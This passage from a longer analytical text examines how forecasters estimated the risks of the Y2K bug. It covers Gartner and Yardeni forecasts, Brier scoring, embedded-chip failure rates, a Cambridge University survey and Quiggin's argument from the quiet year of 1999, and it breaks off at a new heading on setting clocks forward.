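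The ratings are hard to interpret without their definitions. Waddell (1999), in *On This Day Pre-Y2K*, compared the Washington group's scale, as it stood that January, with a rival called the Easterbrook scale. A 5 in Washington meant a mild recession with isolated shortages and runs on banks, and a 10 meant the collapse of the US government and possible famine. On the Easterbrook scale, a 5 meant a depression with 20% unemployment, and a 10 meant military conquest leading to nuclear winter. Waddell preferred the Easterbrook scale because he thought the Washington 10 was "much too likely" to serve as the worst case. The Washington scale also combined several events in each step, so it was unclear how to rate a mild recession without bank runs.

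Koskinen objected that nobody could know how the year would end because so much work was still under way, but uncertainty alone is no reason to refuse a probability. His point about timing was better. The answers were about three months old when the group published them in June, and people had been repairing systems since then.

### Scenarios without percentages

The Naval War College project examined what crises American forces might have to deal with abroad. *Final Report of the Year 2000 International Security Dimension Project* (Barnett, 1999) describes four workshops held between December 1998 and May 1999. About two dozen experts attended each of the first two, with specialists in networks, business and government at the first and specialists in regions of the world at the second. Defence planners attended the third, and people from Wall Street firms attended the fourth.

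Barnett and his colleagues considered separately how many systems would fail and how well a society could cope, which Yardeni had treated as one question. Combining the two gave four patterns, which they named after kinds of bad weather.

| | Robust society | Vulnerable society |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated, short failures | Tornados | Hurricanes |
| Widespread, lasting failures | Flood | Ice Storm |

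Barnett explained the distinction with two patients from his own family. An old man with a slow-growing cancer died within two weeks because his body could not stand the stress of diagnosis, while a two-year-old whose aggressive cancer had spread to both lungs was otherwise healthy enough to survive treatment. Similarly, he thought the failure of 25% of systems in the United States would probably matter much more than the failure of 90% in a small country with few computers. A forecast like Gartner's leaves out how much harm a given failure rate would do to a particular country.

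He declined to attach percentages to the scenarios and warned against reducing the event to a one-to-ten scale. He still included a few numbers, such as failures peaking at around half of all networks in the Flood, but gave no source for that figure. His best guess was that the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia would see Tornados, and France, Germany, Italy and Japan something closer to Hurricanes. An Ice Storm, if one came at all, would most likely hit countries such as Russia, China or India, and poorer countries would get the Flood. These guesses relied on Gartner's estimates, which he knew came largely from what countries and companies reported about themselves.

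When the project began in 1998, most people Barnett met thought the United States was the most vulnerable country because it had the most computers. A year later they thought it was among the least vulnerable because it had done the most repairs. Barnett remarked that both views made sense. This is a reason to be wary of such arguments, since they could plausibly support either answer.

The scenarios were useful to military planners, who could prepare for familiar work such as disaster relief without knowing how likely each scenario was. But the four patterns cover almost every possible outcome, and Barnett expected to see versions of all of them somewhere in the world at the same time. Hardly anything that happened in January 2000 could have counted against them, though the guesses about individual countries were specific enough to be wrong.

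### Scoring a forecast of one event

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

score = (p − o)²

A perfect forecast has a Brier score of 0 and the worst possible has a score of 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters expect to do best by reporting the probability they believe, because a forecaster who believes it is q and announces p expects to score q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q.

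The severe global recession that Yardeni forecast did not happen. American output grew 4.2% over the year to the end of 1999, according to the *Economic Report of the President* (2000), and the next American recession began in March 2001. The table compares his forecast with some lower ones, including one based only on how often American recessions had begun, with no allowance for the bug. Nine began between 1946 and 1999, or about one every six years.

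| Forecast | Probability of recession | Score, given none came | Score if one had come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yardeni, July 1998 | 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Webster, before the Senate report | 34% | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Yardeni, July 1997 | 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Past frequency | 17% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Implied by the economists' average | 6% | 0.004 | 0.88 |

The comparison is a little unfair, because Yardeni was forecasting a severe global recession and Webster an American one. Still, Yardeni's earliest forecast scored better than the later ones he made over a year of reading progress reports.

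The absence of a recession is only modest evidence against his method. A forecaster is well calibrated if events that he calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and nobody can check that with one event. If 70% was right, there was a 30% chance of no recession. If the economists' 6% was right, the chance was 94%. The outcome therefore favours the economists' figure by 94 to 30, or about three to one. Someone who had found the two figures equally believable should now give the economists' figure a probability of about 76%. Three independent events with the same forecasts and the same result would raise the ratio to about 30 to one. The calculation doesn't account for the possibility that repairs prevented the recession.

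One way to get around the shortage of events is to score smaller predictions. Yardeni expected interruptions at the tax service, in air traffic control and in the power grid, according to Route Fifty's *2000 could cause recession, experts say*. Webster predicted that American air traffic would run at 20% of its normal level for the first two weeks of January, which anyone could check. But these predictions share an assumption about how badly the repairs would go. If that assumption was wrong, they would all be wrong together, and ten misses would be little more informative than one.

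Anderson's score can depend heavily on how the outcomes are defined. His 5% for a national breakdown, which did not happen, has an excellent squared error of 0.0025. Adding the squared errors for all four of his probabilities gives a total between 0 (best) and 2 (worst). If the outcome was "no measurable damage", his total is 1.03, which is worse than the 0.75 he would have got by giving each outcome 25%. If it was "indirect harm from abroad", his total is 0.23. He did not define measurable damage, and in December 1999 he noted a modest spike in orders for electronic components, which a strict judge might count as damage.

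### What a seller's warning is worth

Some of the people warning about the bug earned money from it, and Anderson had seen a similar interest lead to exaggerated warnings. In the days of large mainframes, he writes, computer makers sponsored research on disaster recovery because a company that wanted a backup site had to buy a second machine. Many of the resulting papers claimed that the average firm could not survive long without its computers. In the early 1990s, an IRA bomb in the City of London destroyed the systems of hundreds of firms. Some banks lost access to their data for days, but Anderson knew of no report that any firm had gone out of business.

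A warning is evidence of danger only if the person giving it would have been less likely to do so had there been no danger. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% belief in serious disruption. If a consultant would sound the alarm 95% of the time when the danger was real and 80% of the time when it wasn't, the consultant's warning should raise that belief to only about 12%. If an engineer with nothing to sell would warn in 80% of real cases and 20% of false ones, the engineer's warning should raise it to about 31%. These percentages are invented, but the gap between the two results is the reason to ask who is paying for a forecast. A seller's warning should count for little, but it is not evidence that there is no danger.

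Commercial interest does not explain Yardeni's 70% estimate very well. He worked for a bank, had been optimistic about the stock market for more than ten years, and took much of his evidence from government documents. Webster had a book to sell and cited it throughout his comments on the Senate report, but he also told readers that he would keep most of his money in the bank and that planes would not fall out of the sky. Many members of the Washington group earned their living from year 2000 work. If income had determined their forecasts, they should have agreed more, but the group's replies were split between those who expected minor problems and those who expected something much worse.

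Barnett was most worried about self-proclaimed experts who frightened people and then sold them ways to "weather the storm". He thought their warnings could do harm of their own, mainly by making officials so afraid of public panic that they held back information. He mostly excused the firms that did the repairs.

The press could also skew the forecasts that reached the public, even when the forecaster had nothing to sell. Anderson's warnings in 1997 and 1998 got extensive coverage, but by December 1999 he found that journalists thought his reassurance was boring.

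## Estimating the faults hidden in embedded chips

A faulty controller in a hospital or a water plant could hurt people, whereas a late payroll run costs money. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported that by early 1999 engineers had found date faults in medical devices, airport runway lights, and water and electricity controls. Nobody knew how many other embedded systems had the fault, because their programs were stored in chips, often without documentation, and the owner of a device such as a pump controller rarely had its code.

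In its final report, the Senate committee wrote that projections from late 1998 and early 1999 had put the failure rate of embedded chips at 2% to 3%, whereas testing in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to 0.001%. The later rate is at least 2,000 times lower. Repairs may explain some of the drop, but much of it probably came from changes in what people were counting.

### Five conditions for a dangerous failure

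For the date bug to make an embedded system dangerous, five things had to be true. The system had a clock that kept calendar time, and the clock held a year. The software used the year and got it wrong. The error stopped the system from doing its job, and nobody could step in and do the job another way. So the estimate is a product:

dangerous systems = N × clock × year × misuse × stoppage × no override

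N is the number of systems, and each of the other terms is the share of the remaining systems that meets the next condition. Errors multiply here as they did in Jones's damage estimate. If each of the five guesses is a little under five times too high, the result is 2,000 to 3,000 times too high, an error as large as the gap between the committee's two figures.

Most chips could be left out of the estimates because they had no real-time clock, the kind that keeps the date. Andy Kyte of Gartner said in a talk reported by Tech Monitor that more than 80% of all silicon devices were microcontrollers, the simple chips in refrigerators, door chimes and washing machines, which rarely come with a real-time clock. The word "clock" caused some confusion because engineers also use it for a circuit that keeps no date and so cannot get one wrong. Berger (1998) explained in *A Primer on Embedded Systems*,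 written for the American power industry's research institute, that every microprocessor needs this circuit to send out regular pulses, perhaps 20 million a second, which keep its operations in step.

Other devices kept time but did not need the year. A lift controller may run one program on weekdays and another at weekends, but Turley (1997), in *Year 2000 Leaves Programmers Unruffled*, pointed out that it does not usually behave differently in different years. If it counts the days of the week, the new century cannot affect it. If it works out the weekday from the date, it may mistake Saturday 1 January 2000 for Monday 1 January 1900 and run the weekday program.

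Some embedded chips kept track of the year, but their owners never used it. John Gunn checked the chips that controlled sludge reactors and sedimentation tanks at a waste treatment plant in North Shore City, New Zealand. He told the NZ Herald that most were no threat because the plant did not use their date functions.

Many systems did use the year but would have kept working with a wrong one. Berger describes a sensor that measures the flow of water in a pipe, which might carry cooling water to a reactor. Its microprocessor sounds an alarm if the flow falls below a minimum, and it sends the reading to a central computer with a date such as 12,AUG,98. A wrong century would spoil the date in that message, but the alarm doesn't depend on the date. Kopp (1999), in *Embedded Systems and Y2K*, called damage to records a "beancounting failure", as opposed to a functional failure, in which the system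 crashes or hangs. Kopp, who had written embedded code, warned that in a badly designed system, a crash in the part that keeps the log may bring down the rest.

The aluminium plant that shut down on the last day of 1996 met all the conditions, although its fault came from a leap year rather than the change of century. Its sister plant ran the same software and met every condition except the one about override. So even a perfect examination of the code would not have shown an engineer which of the two plants was in danger.

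The "misuse" term, by contrast, gets larger as more parts of a system handle the date. Kopp lists five layers where a date fault can enter, from the clock chip, through the small driver program that reads it, up to the application, and a fault in any one of them is enough. If each layer handles 2000 correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five do so 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time, and 23% of the systems that use the year have a fault. The great majority of devices could therefore have been harmless even if a large share of the date-using ones were defective.

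The layers also made inspection unreliable. Berger gives the example of a manufacturer that fits a new clock chip with a four-digit year but keeps a driver that strips off the century, because the older application expects two digits. An inspector who identified the chip would pass the device. Berger's company also examined a remote terminal unit, which passes readings from equipment in the field to a control centre, and saw no clock chip on its circuit board. When the engineers replaced its processor with an emulator, a tool that lets them watch each operation, they found that the unit was handling dates.

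### The published estimates

Thomas quotes a British government report estimating that about 7 billion embedded systems were distributed worldwide in 1996. Research in 1997 found that around 5% of embedded systems failed compliance tests. The failure rate was typically about 15% in manufacturing and between 50% and 80% for the more sophisticated systems.

Later counts were much higher. A January 1999 passage from *Scientific American*, copied out by a mailing list member, gave 32 to 40 billion chips, while the NZ Herald cited a Gartner estimate of 50 billion devices. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* put the number of chips in the United States alone at 35 billion. The highest estimate came from Roger Patrick, who ran year 2000 services at the contractor TRW. He wrote in RT Magazine that many leading authorities, whom he did not name, agreed on more than 70 billion systems, of which 7% to 8% might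 fail.

| Source | Date of estimate | Unit | Number | Share expected to fail | Failures implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British government, in Thomas | 1996–97 | Systems | 7 billion | 5% | 350 million |
| *Scientific American* | January 1999 | Chips | 32–40 billion | None given | "Millions" |
| FindLaw, United States only | 1998–99 | Chips | 35 billion | 1–5% | 350 million to 1.75 billion |
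| RT Magazine | 1999 | Systems | Over 70 billion | 7–8% | About 5 billion or more |
| Senate committee, earlier rate | Late 1998 to early 1999 | Chips | None given | 2–3% | 1 to 1.5 billion, if there were 50 billion chips |
| Senate committee, later rate | Late 1999 | Chips | None given | 0.001% | 500,000, if there were 50 billion chips |

Patrick's numbers imply almost one failure for every person alive. FindLaw's figure of 35 billion American chips resembles the world total in *Scientific American*, and somebody may have copied a world total and left out the word "world". The Senate committee thought the United States had a quarter of the world's computer assets, so 35 billion American chips would mean about 140 billion worldwide, twice the highest figure anyone else gave. The British figure of 7 billion could be compatible with Gartner's 50 billion if "distributed" meant sold in that one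 year, but the wording is unclear.

The committee's earlier rate also fits badly with its own statements at the time. In early 1999 it expected that "potentially millions" of chips might have to be replaced, but 2% of 50 billion is a billion. Either nobody multiplied the rate by the number of chips, or the rate described a much smaller group than all the chips in the world. The estimate in *Scientific American* was already much closer to the later figure. Five million faults among 40 billion chips, for example, would be about 0.01%.

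### What engineers found in plants

The most informative test took place at the San Onofre nuclear power station in California. *Fears of Y2K Power Failures Dim*, a Los Angeles Times article from the spring of 1999, reports that Robert Haverkamp and a team of 45 people spent four months on the plant's 190,000 devices. Of these, 32,000 were electronic, and only 2,900 of those had computer chips. Those 2,900 devices were of 356 types, about a third of which were sensitive to dates. The team needed to replace 38 types, a few hundred devices in all.

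If "a few hundred" means 300, the same result can give a failure rate of almost anything from zero to 40%.

| What the rate describes | Total | Share with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Every device in the plant | 190,000 | 0.2% |
| Electronic devices | 32,000 | 1% |
| Devices with computer chips | 2,900 | 10% |
| Types of item with chips | 356 | 11% |
| Date-sensitive types | About 120 | 32% |
| Digital devices with a time function | Not given | About 40% |
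| Devices whose fault could shut down the plant | 190,000 | 0% |

Haverkamp gave the 40% figure himself, and added that none of the faults could have forced a shutdown.

Southern California Edison, a large utility, had about 440,000 components of 2,300 types in its power system, and found about three dozen defective types. John Ballance, who managed its grid operations, said the digital devices used time almost entirely for record-keeping, so the power would have stayed on even if some had failed.

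The wider industry had similar results. By the end of November 1998, utilities had tested more than 44% of their mission-critical components, according to figures that Modern Power Systems took from the North American Electric Reliability Council, the industry body that coordinates the grid. A small percentage had trouble with dates, typically showing a wrong date in a log or on a display. Europhysics News (1999) quotes the council as saying that no nuclear facility had found a date fault that would have prevented safety systems from shutting down a plant. Such results were to be expected, according to ABB Review, the journal of an electrical equipment manufacturer, because the controls that balance supply and demand respond to the frequency of the current and do not need the date. ABB had an interest in reassuring its customers, but engineers at other companies could check this claim.

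Power stations were easier than many other places, though. The Senate committee noted that nuclear plants ran largely on old analogue technology and had fewer date problems than modern fossil-fuel plants. A newer factory could be worse. Thomas quotes a report by the International Y2K Cooperation Center on Kraft, the food company, which tested 832 programmable controllers in its factories. About 83 had a function that used dates, and 4% of those went wrong in 2000, or about three controllers (0.4% of the total). The share is small, but Kraft classed every controller as critical. If it had no reliable record that a line had cooked the food properly, it had to stop the process and destroy the food.

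In mid-1997 Chrysler tested a whole plant at once by stopping its Sterling Heights assembly plant and turning the clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down and would not let anyone in or out, and the time clocks used for payroll stopped working. Chrysler's chairman, Robert Eaton, described these results as surprises. Nobody could have predicted them from a failure rate per chip, because a single entry system may control every door.

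Hospitals had worried most about devices such as defibrillators. Michael De Coursey, who oversaw 14,000 pieces of medical equipment at Auckland Healthcare, told the NZ Herald that his engineers had found none that threatened patients. If a device had a fault, staff usually only needed to reset its date, and the engineers attached bright labels with instructions. Such a fault counts as a failure in a compliance test, but the label removes most of the danger.

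### Where a factor of 2,000 could come from

Some of the gap comes from the choice of unit to count, which also mattered for Gartner's company ratings. The Senate committee's early 1999 report said that one circuit board could hold 20 to 50 chips. If a single faulty chip can disable its board, a low failure rate for chips becomes a rate 20 to 50 times higher for boards. Larger units raise the rate further. Vernon Anderson (1999), in *Occupational Safety and Health Implications of the Millennium Bug*, compared connected control systems to Christmas lights wired in series, where one failure puts out the whole string. Berger noted that an engineer could call any group of connected devices an embedded system, so the unit has no natural upper limit.

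Testing only suspect equipment could have had a larger effect on the estimates. Engineers sensibly began with equipment that used dates, and a high share of it failed. At San Onofre, applying the 40% rate for devices with a time function to all 190,000 devices would predict 76,000 faulty ones, about 250 times the number the team had to replace. The British figure of 50% to 80% for sophisticated systems would be just as misleading if applied to refrigerators.

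Multiplying the factor of 250 for selection by the factor of 20 for the unit gives 5,000, which is more than enough to cover the gap. San Onofre is only one plant, and nobody knows whether the 2% to 3% was a share of suspect devices or of boards. But a gap of this size could have arisen even if no chip behaved better in late 1999 than people had expected a year earlier.

The estimates may also have depended heavily on the definition of failure. A device that printed "1900" in its log would fail a compliance test, even if the pump kept running, which was what mattered to a plant manager. By the manager's definition, Haverkamp's rate was zero. Precaution also pushed up the number of supposed faults. Gunn's team replaced every chip with any suggestion of date dependency, and he admitted that they "may have caused problems but you can never be sure". Anyone who later counted those replacements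 as faults would have overstated the danger. Thomas adds that some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, because they wanted to sell upgrades.

Gartner's estimated failure rates differed so much between kinds of chip and system that someone could easily quote the wrong one. Kyte expected one microcontroller in 100,000 to fail. Among microprocessors with a real-time clock on the same board, he expected 7% to have a passing fault and 2% a lasting one. He put the rate below 0.25% for microprocessors that got the time from elsewhere, such as over a network, and at 35% or more for large embedded systems, such as those that run factory floors and telephone exchanges.

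The committee's 0.001% matches Gartner's rate for microcontrollers, and the lower end of its earlier range, 2%, matches Gartner's rate for lasting faults in microprocessors that sit beside a clock. This may be a coincidence, since the committee attributed the 0.001% to testing. But neither figure fits the overall rate that Gartner's rates imply for all chips together. If 80% of 50 billion devices were microcontrollers, those would produce 400,000 failures. The other 10 billion devices would produce 200 million lasting faults if every one had a clock on its board, and up to 25 million if they all got the time from elsewhere. Even 200 million is only 0.4% of all devices, far below 2%, while 25 million is 0.05%, or 50 times the committee's later rate of 0.001%.

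The committee did not say who did the late testing, how many chips they tested, or whether repair teams had already replaced the bad ones. If repair teams had, 0.001% may be a fair estimate of the faults left in January 2000 but understate how many there would have been without repairs. It is safer to conclude that the earlier rate was much too high for chips in general than that the later one is accurate.

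### When a tiny rate still matters

Dataquest's *Embedded '00's* argued that even if 1% of the billions of embedded systems failed, the impact would be significant. That is true, but most of those systems were in things like shavers and video recorders, so the number of failures is a poor measure of the harm.

A better argument is that a few failures in the wrong places could do great damage. Heathrow Airport told Thomas that it would have to close if its lifts failed. The Senate committee found no comprehensive study of how many power companies would have to fail to endanger the whole grid, but some experts suggested that a very small percentage might be enough if they were in key locations. The International Y2K Cooperation Center thought that affected programmable controllers tended to fail catastrophically, because the date was central to how they worked and their programs did little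 to handle errors. If the Center was right, Turley's harmless lifts were a poor guide to industrial controllers.

If a plant has 2,900 devices with chips, as San Onofre did, and each has an independent 0.001% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 3%. Across 103 such plants, the number of commercial reactors in the United States, the expected total is about three failures. If each device has a 2% chance of failing, the expected number is 58 per plant. At the low rate, the important question is whether the failing device is one the plant can't do without. According to EHS Today's *Nuclear Plants Sail Smoothly Through Y2K* (2000), at least seven American reactors reported date glitches on the night of the rollover, all in support computers and none in plant operation.

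The weak assumption is that failures are independent, as it was for organisations that all ran the same program. Half a million failures could include every unit of one popular model. RT Magazine gives the example of infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein. A hospital can cope when one pump stops, but patients are in serious danger if all its pumps stop on the same morning.

A low fault rate does not make the search much less work. Haverkamp's team spent about 180 person-months finding 38 faulty types, and had to check the harmless ones too. Steve Malowney, who ran the year 2000 project at Sempra Energy, a Californian gas and electricity group, said the biggest effort was "just making the lists of everything". But owners searched critical equipment hardest, and staff were most likely to be standing by to take over from it, so the low rate at San Onofre is fairly good evidence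 about other old nuclear plants. It is weaker evidence about small rural utilities, which Senator Bennett, the committee's chairman, feared could not afford the same search.

### A checklist for estimating a hidden fault

- Write down the unit before the percentage, and keep to it. A rate per chip, per board and per factory can differ by a factor of hundreds without any disagreement about the facts.
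- Multiply the rate by the total and see whether the answer is believable. This takes a minute, and it would have exposed the conflict between 2% to 3% of all chips and "potentially millions" of replacements.
- Estimate each condition in the chain separately, with its own range. A single overall guess hides which condition is doing the work.
- Find out how the tested items came to be tested. If engineers picked them because they looked suspicious, apply the result only to other suspicious items, and make a separate estimate for the rest.
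- Sort faults by what they do. A device that stops, a device that prints the wrong year and a device that someone replaced just in case belong in three different columns.
- Keep unexamined items apart from sound ones. Vernon Anderson reports that the Defense Department reviewed 3,962 systems and concluded that about 25% needed some level of fixing. It was renovating 623, but about 1,900 still needed investigation, so the true share could have been anywhere from 16% to 64%. The categories he lists also fall 229 short of the total.
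- Count distinct designs as well as devices, and check that a design really is uniform. The Senate committee warned that two units with the same name, model number and year could contain different mixes of chips, so a test of one might not cover the other.
- Give little weight to a supplier's assurance. Suppliers had reasons to exaggerate faults, to sell upgrades, and reasons to conceal them, for fear of lawsuits. In a survey by the consultancy Cutter Consortium, which Enterprise Systems Journal's *Organizations Waiting to See About Embedded Systems* reported, roughly two thirds of organisations were relying on what the manufacturer told them, and fewer than half had managed to roll an embedded system's date forward and watch what happened.
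- Test the whole system as well as its parts. In NIST's *Secretary Daley Urges Vigilance on Y2K Problem* (1999), published less than six weeks before the deadline, the agency warned that many important systems might not have had adequate testing and urged owners to test critical ones from end to end.
- Ask who could take over by hand, how quickly, and whether they would know in time.

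## Replacing estimates with tests, samples and early dates

In February 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (1999) told other senators that it could not predict what would happen on 1 January 2000. "The data simply does not exist," it wrote. Many companies had already had date failures, but nobody had seen every system reach 2000 at once. People still had ten months to gather better evidence. They could inspect the systems in a sample of organisations, watch for failures on dates in 1999 that were expected to set off some of the same faults, or set a computer's clock forward and see what broke.

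### A survey of one university

Cambridge University was a good place to take a sample because it worked like a collection of small organisations. It had more than 100 departments and institutes and about 30 colleges, which ran most of their own affairs. Medical departments treated patients, engineers operated gas turbines, and the colleges did much the same work as hotels.

Ross Anderson sat on the university's year 2000 committee. After the July 1998 seminar where he gave his probabilities, each department listed its systems and marked the essential ones. It then tested them or, where testing was impossible or risky, asked the supplier. The departments reported back in early 1999, but Anderson did not publish the results until December. Most systems were fine, and he sorted the rest into five categories.

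| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1. Staff can reset the date by hand after New Year | Mostly personal computers, and some pH meters |
| 2. The fault does not matter to the users | A heart recorder that puts the wrong date on a tape doctors interpret straight away |
| 3. The fault affects only the researchers who own the system | Instruments that departments built themselves |
| 4. The system would have failed, but the supplier delivered a patch in time | Large equipment such as NMR scanners |
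| 5. The system would fail and nobody could patch it, so the university replaced it | Radiation counters, two door-entry systems, three intruder alarms |

Anderson judged that no system in category 5 would have caused a catastrophe if the fault had gone unnoticed until New Year. If a door-entry system failed, for example, someone could fit an ordinary metal lock in half an hour.

Finding no serious cases in about 130 bodies does not prove that the rate is zero. If each body independently has a probability p of containing one, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)¹³⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

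p = 1 − 0.05^(1/130) ≈ 2.3%

Anderson's summary mentions "somewhat over" 150 bodies, which would lower the bound to 2.0%. Dividing 3 by the number of bodies is a quick way to get nearly the same bound.

Both figures are far below Gartner's forecast for small organisations. Lou Marcoccio, who directed its year 2000 research, told senators in October 1998 that 50% to 60% of companies and agencies with fewer than 2,000 employees would have at least one mission-critical failure. His evidence, in the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Small Businesses to Global Corporations* (1999), also defines the term, which the published country ratings did not. A failure was mission-critical if it shut down the business, endangered someone's health, or caused a considerable loss of revenue, a significant loss of customers or significant legal costs. Anderson's "catastrophe" sounds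 worse than that, so he and Gartner were not measuring quite the same thing. But the sort of workaround he describes would have prevented most of the losses on Gartner's list too.

The survey has other weaknesses. Anderson concluded that small business owners who were doing nothing about the bug were probably acting rationally. But his detailed argument covers only category 5, and the systems in category 4 would have failed without patches, which an owner who did nothing would not have installed. The 130 bodies were also not fully independent, since many bought the same equipment from the same suppliers. If they were only as informative as 30 independent organisations, the bound would rise to 9.5%. However, the departments tended to exaggerate their problems. Some asked to replace computers that others were content to reset by hand, and one asked for a new microwave oven for its staff room.

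The survey is good evidence about other small organisations, most of which could go back to paper for a while. Anderson's own laboratory, for example, wrote only 200 to 300 cheques a month. A clearing bank, one of the large banks through which others settle their payments, could not go back to paper, and Anderson had heard rumours that at least one was misleading itself about its progress. The university had nothing like a bank's central systems or the systems that decide which power stations should run. Some engineers told Anderson that these dispatching systems were the critical weak point because nobody could test them in advance, while others thought they would be easy to fix and worried about remote substations. Surveying another 1,000 university departments without finding a serious case would lower the bound for departments to about 0.3%, but would not help settle that disagreement.

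### Which early dates could trigger the bug

A precursor date is a date before 1 January 2000 on which some date-related failures should already have appeared. The most useful were those on which programs had to calculate with dates in 2000. In 1986 Anderson was working at a clearing bank that was installing accounting software with two-digit years, and his manager worked out the order in which it would fail. The software would fail on 180-day deposits in early July 1999, on 90-day deposits in early October, and on current accounts at New Year.

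Financial years also brought dates in 2000 into use early. An organisation whose year began on 1 April 1999 would have to process them, as Archives of IT points out. In Route Fifty's *Beat the Clock* (1999), Marcoccio predicted a wave of errors from July, when many organisations started a new financial year and ran six-month forecasts. He expected more in October, when the US federal government and a third of American companies started theirs. According to Computerworld's *y2k effects last throughout 2000* (1999), he thought the number of transactions involving 2000 would be 800% higher in the last quarter of 1999 than a year earlier.

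Payment cards ran into the problem even earlier. About 10% of Visa's card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999, the Gulf Times reports, so Visa asked its member banks to stop issuing them. It threatened fines of up to £10,000 a month until the banks had corrected their systems. The failure was real, but Visa could easily avoid it by keeping the later expiry dates out of the system while the banks made repairs, whereas nobody could postpone 1 January 2000 itself.

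Some of the better-known dates were much weaker tests. On 1 January 1999, taxi meters in Singapore went dark and those in Sweden charged far too little. Computers at three Swedish airports also failed to issue temporary passports. CNNfn's *Y2K bug rears its ugly head* (1999) explains that some computers work out today's date by counting back from the start of the next year, which on that day was 2000. The date therefore tested only systems that worked this way or handled dates a full year ahead.

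People worried about 9 September 1999 because programmers had sometimes used 9999 to mark the end of a file. But a program that uses two digits each for the day and month stores the date as 990909, which it would not confuse with 9999. The day was more useful as a rehearsal than as evidence about the bug. Singapore's government expected no major issues, according to its media and communications authority (IMDA, 1999), and thought its agencies could use the day to rehearse their plans for New Year's Eve.

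The GPS satellite system had a separate date fault. It counted weeks from January 1980 with a ten-digit binary number, which went back to zero after 1,024 weeks, in August 1999. The reset tested whether engineers could deal with a known date fault on time, and it went smoothly. But it is poor evidence about how many programs stored the year as two digits.

The useful early dates did produce failures. The Senate committee reported that, in a Cap Gemini survey of 128 large American companies, 7% had experienced a year 2000 problem by December 1997 and 37% by March 1998. ESJ's *The Y2K Bug Has Already Struck En Masse* (1999) put the figure at 75% by the late summer of 1999. Only 2% reported "business disruptions", but 99% expected failures to increase, according to ESJ's *62% of Major Firms Doubt Full Year 2000 Compliance* (1999).

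### Quiggin's inference from a quiet 1999

The Australian economist John Quiggin thought these dates had settled the question. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he wrote that Gartner had expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, he argued, the best estimate for 2000 was zero, even without further repairs. He therefore favoured "fix on failure" for most systems, which means repairing a system only if it fails. Quiggin had published sceptical articles about the bug in 1999, so he was not relying only on hindsight, but he did have a reputation as a sceptic to defend.

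Zero is the single most likely value, but the true number could be higher. If critical failures happen independently and the expected number for 1999 is λ, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ). This falls to 5% when λ is about 3. The 95% upper bound for 1999 is therefore 3 expected failures, and if a share s of all failures was due that year, the bound for the rest is

3 × (1 − s) / s

With s = 35%, this comes to about 5.6. Someone who began by treating every possible number as equally likely would give only a 35% chance of seeing no critical failures after 1999.

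Even so, 5.6 critical failures would be far fewer than the hundreds or thousands that forecasters who expected a recession had in mind. If Quiggin's assumptions were sound, his argument seriously weakened their case.

The bound depends heavily on when failures were due, and Gartner's timing was less clear than Quiggin suggested. In April 1999, Gartner expected 25% of all problems to occur in 1999, 55% in 2000 and 15% in 2001. It also expected about 10% in the two weeks after New Year, which presumably overlapped with the 55%. Quiggin's 35% may come from adding the 25% and the 10%. His later essay *Y2K* gives the share due before 2000 as around 30%.

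| Share of failures already due | Where the share comes from | Upper bound on the failures still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | Quiggin in 2005 | 5.6 |
| 30% | Quiggin's later essay | 7 |
| 25% | Gartner, April and May 1999 | 9 |
| 12.5% | Gartner, April 1999, at the end of June | 21 |
| 5% | Gartner, October 1999, at the end of September | 57 |

The last two rows matter because Quiggin thought the evidence was "clearly decisive by mid-1999". Gartner expected most of the 1999 problems in the second half of the year, so at most half of the 25% it forecast for 1999 was due by the end of June. In October, according to Computerworld, Marcoccio placed about 25% of problems in the fourth quarter and still expected 55% in 2000. If he also still expected 15% in 2001, only about 5% had been due before October. Either Gartner had moved the failures it predicted to later dates as quiet months went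 by, or a reporter had changed "this year" to "this quarter". If Gartner did move them, its forecast became harder to test as the evidence came in.

In January 2000, Gartner was still defending its forecast of when failures would occur. In CIOL's *Where have all the Y2K bugs gone?* (2000), it said that the date change at midnight had tested embedded devices and some other hardware and software, but that many business programs would not process the new dates until they ran their first weekly, monthly or quarterly cycles. This is true of payroll and accounting programs, but it is a weaker excuse for the lack of critical failures, because businesses usually run their most critical systems every day.

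Quiggin also assumed that the public would hear about critical failures. The White House's year 2000 council, whose final report he quotes, noted that over 70% of companies had experienced glitches and that the public knew about almost none of them. Quiggin took this as support for fix on failure, since the companies had evidently coped. But it also means that the absence of news was weak evidence that there were no failures. If only one critical failure in ten became public, hearing of none would be compatible with 30 expected critical failures in 1999 and 56 afterwards. His assumption was reasonable for failures as large as a long power cut or a bank that couldn't open, because those would have been very hard to hide.

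Cap Gemini's 2% figure also shows that the answer depends on what counts as critical. Some of those "business disruptions" would probably have met Gartner's definition. If a quarter of all failures had come due by the time of the survey, simple extrapolation suggests that about 6% of large companies would have a disruption later, well below the 15% that Gartner predicted for the United States. If only 5% had come due, the same calculation gives 38%.

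Another difficulty is that a sensible manager would first repair the programs due to fail first, so a system that had to work in July 1999 might be ready while one that could wait until January was still untouched. A quiet July is then evidence about repaired systems and does not justify Quiggin's claim that 2000 would be quiet without further work. His best reply is that some organisations that began their 2000 financial year without trouble were poorly prepared. These are the right organisations to look at, but he doesn't say how many there were or what they had left unrepaired.

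The argument fails for embedded systems that could go wrong only at the rollover. Marcoccio told the senators that very few embedded chips would fail, but that most of those failures would come within eight seconds of midnight on 1 January 2000. The share of such failures due in 1999 is close to zero, so the formula sets no upper limit on later failures.

Quiggin argued separately that in embedded systems a change of battery resets the clock, so any device that depended critically on the date would already have failed in ordinary use. This is a good reason to expect few such devices, but the aluminium plant that shut down on the last day of 1996 did depend on the date, and its designers had not noticed. The shutdown also weakens his argument that earlier leap years had caused only trivial problems.

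### Setting the clocks forward

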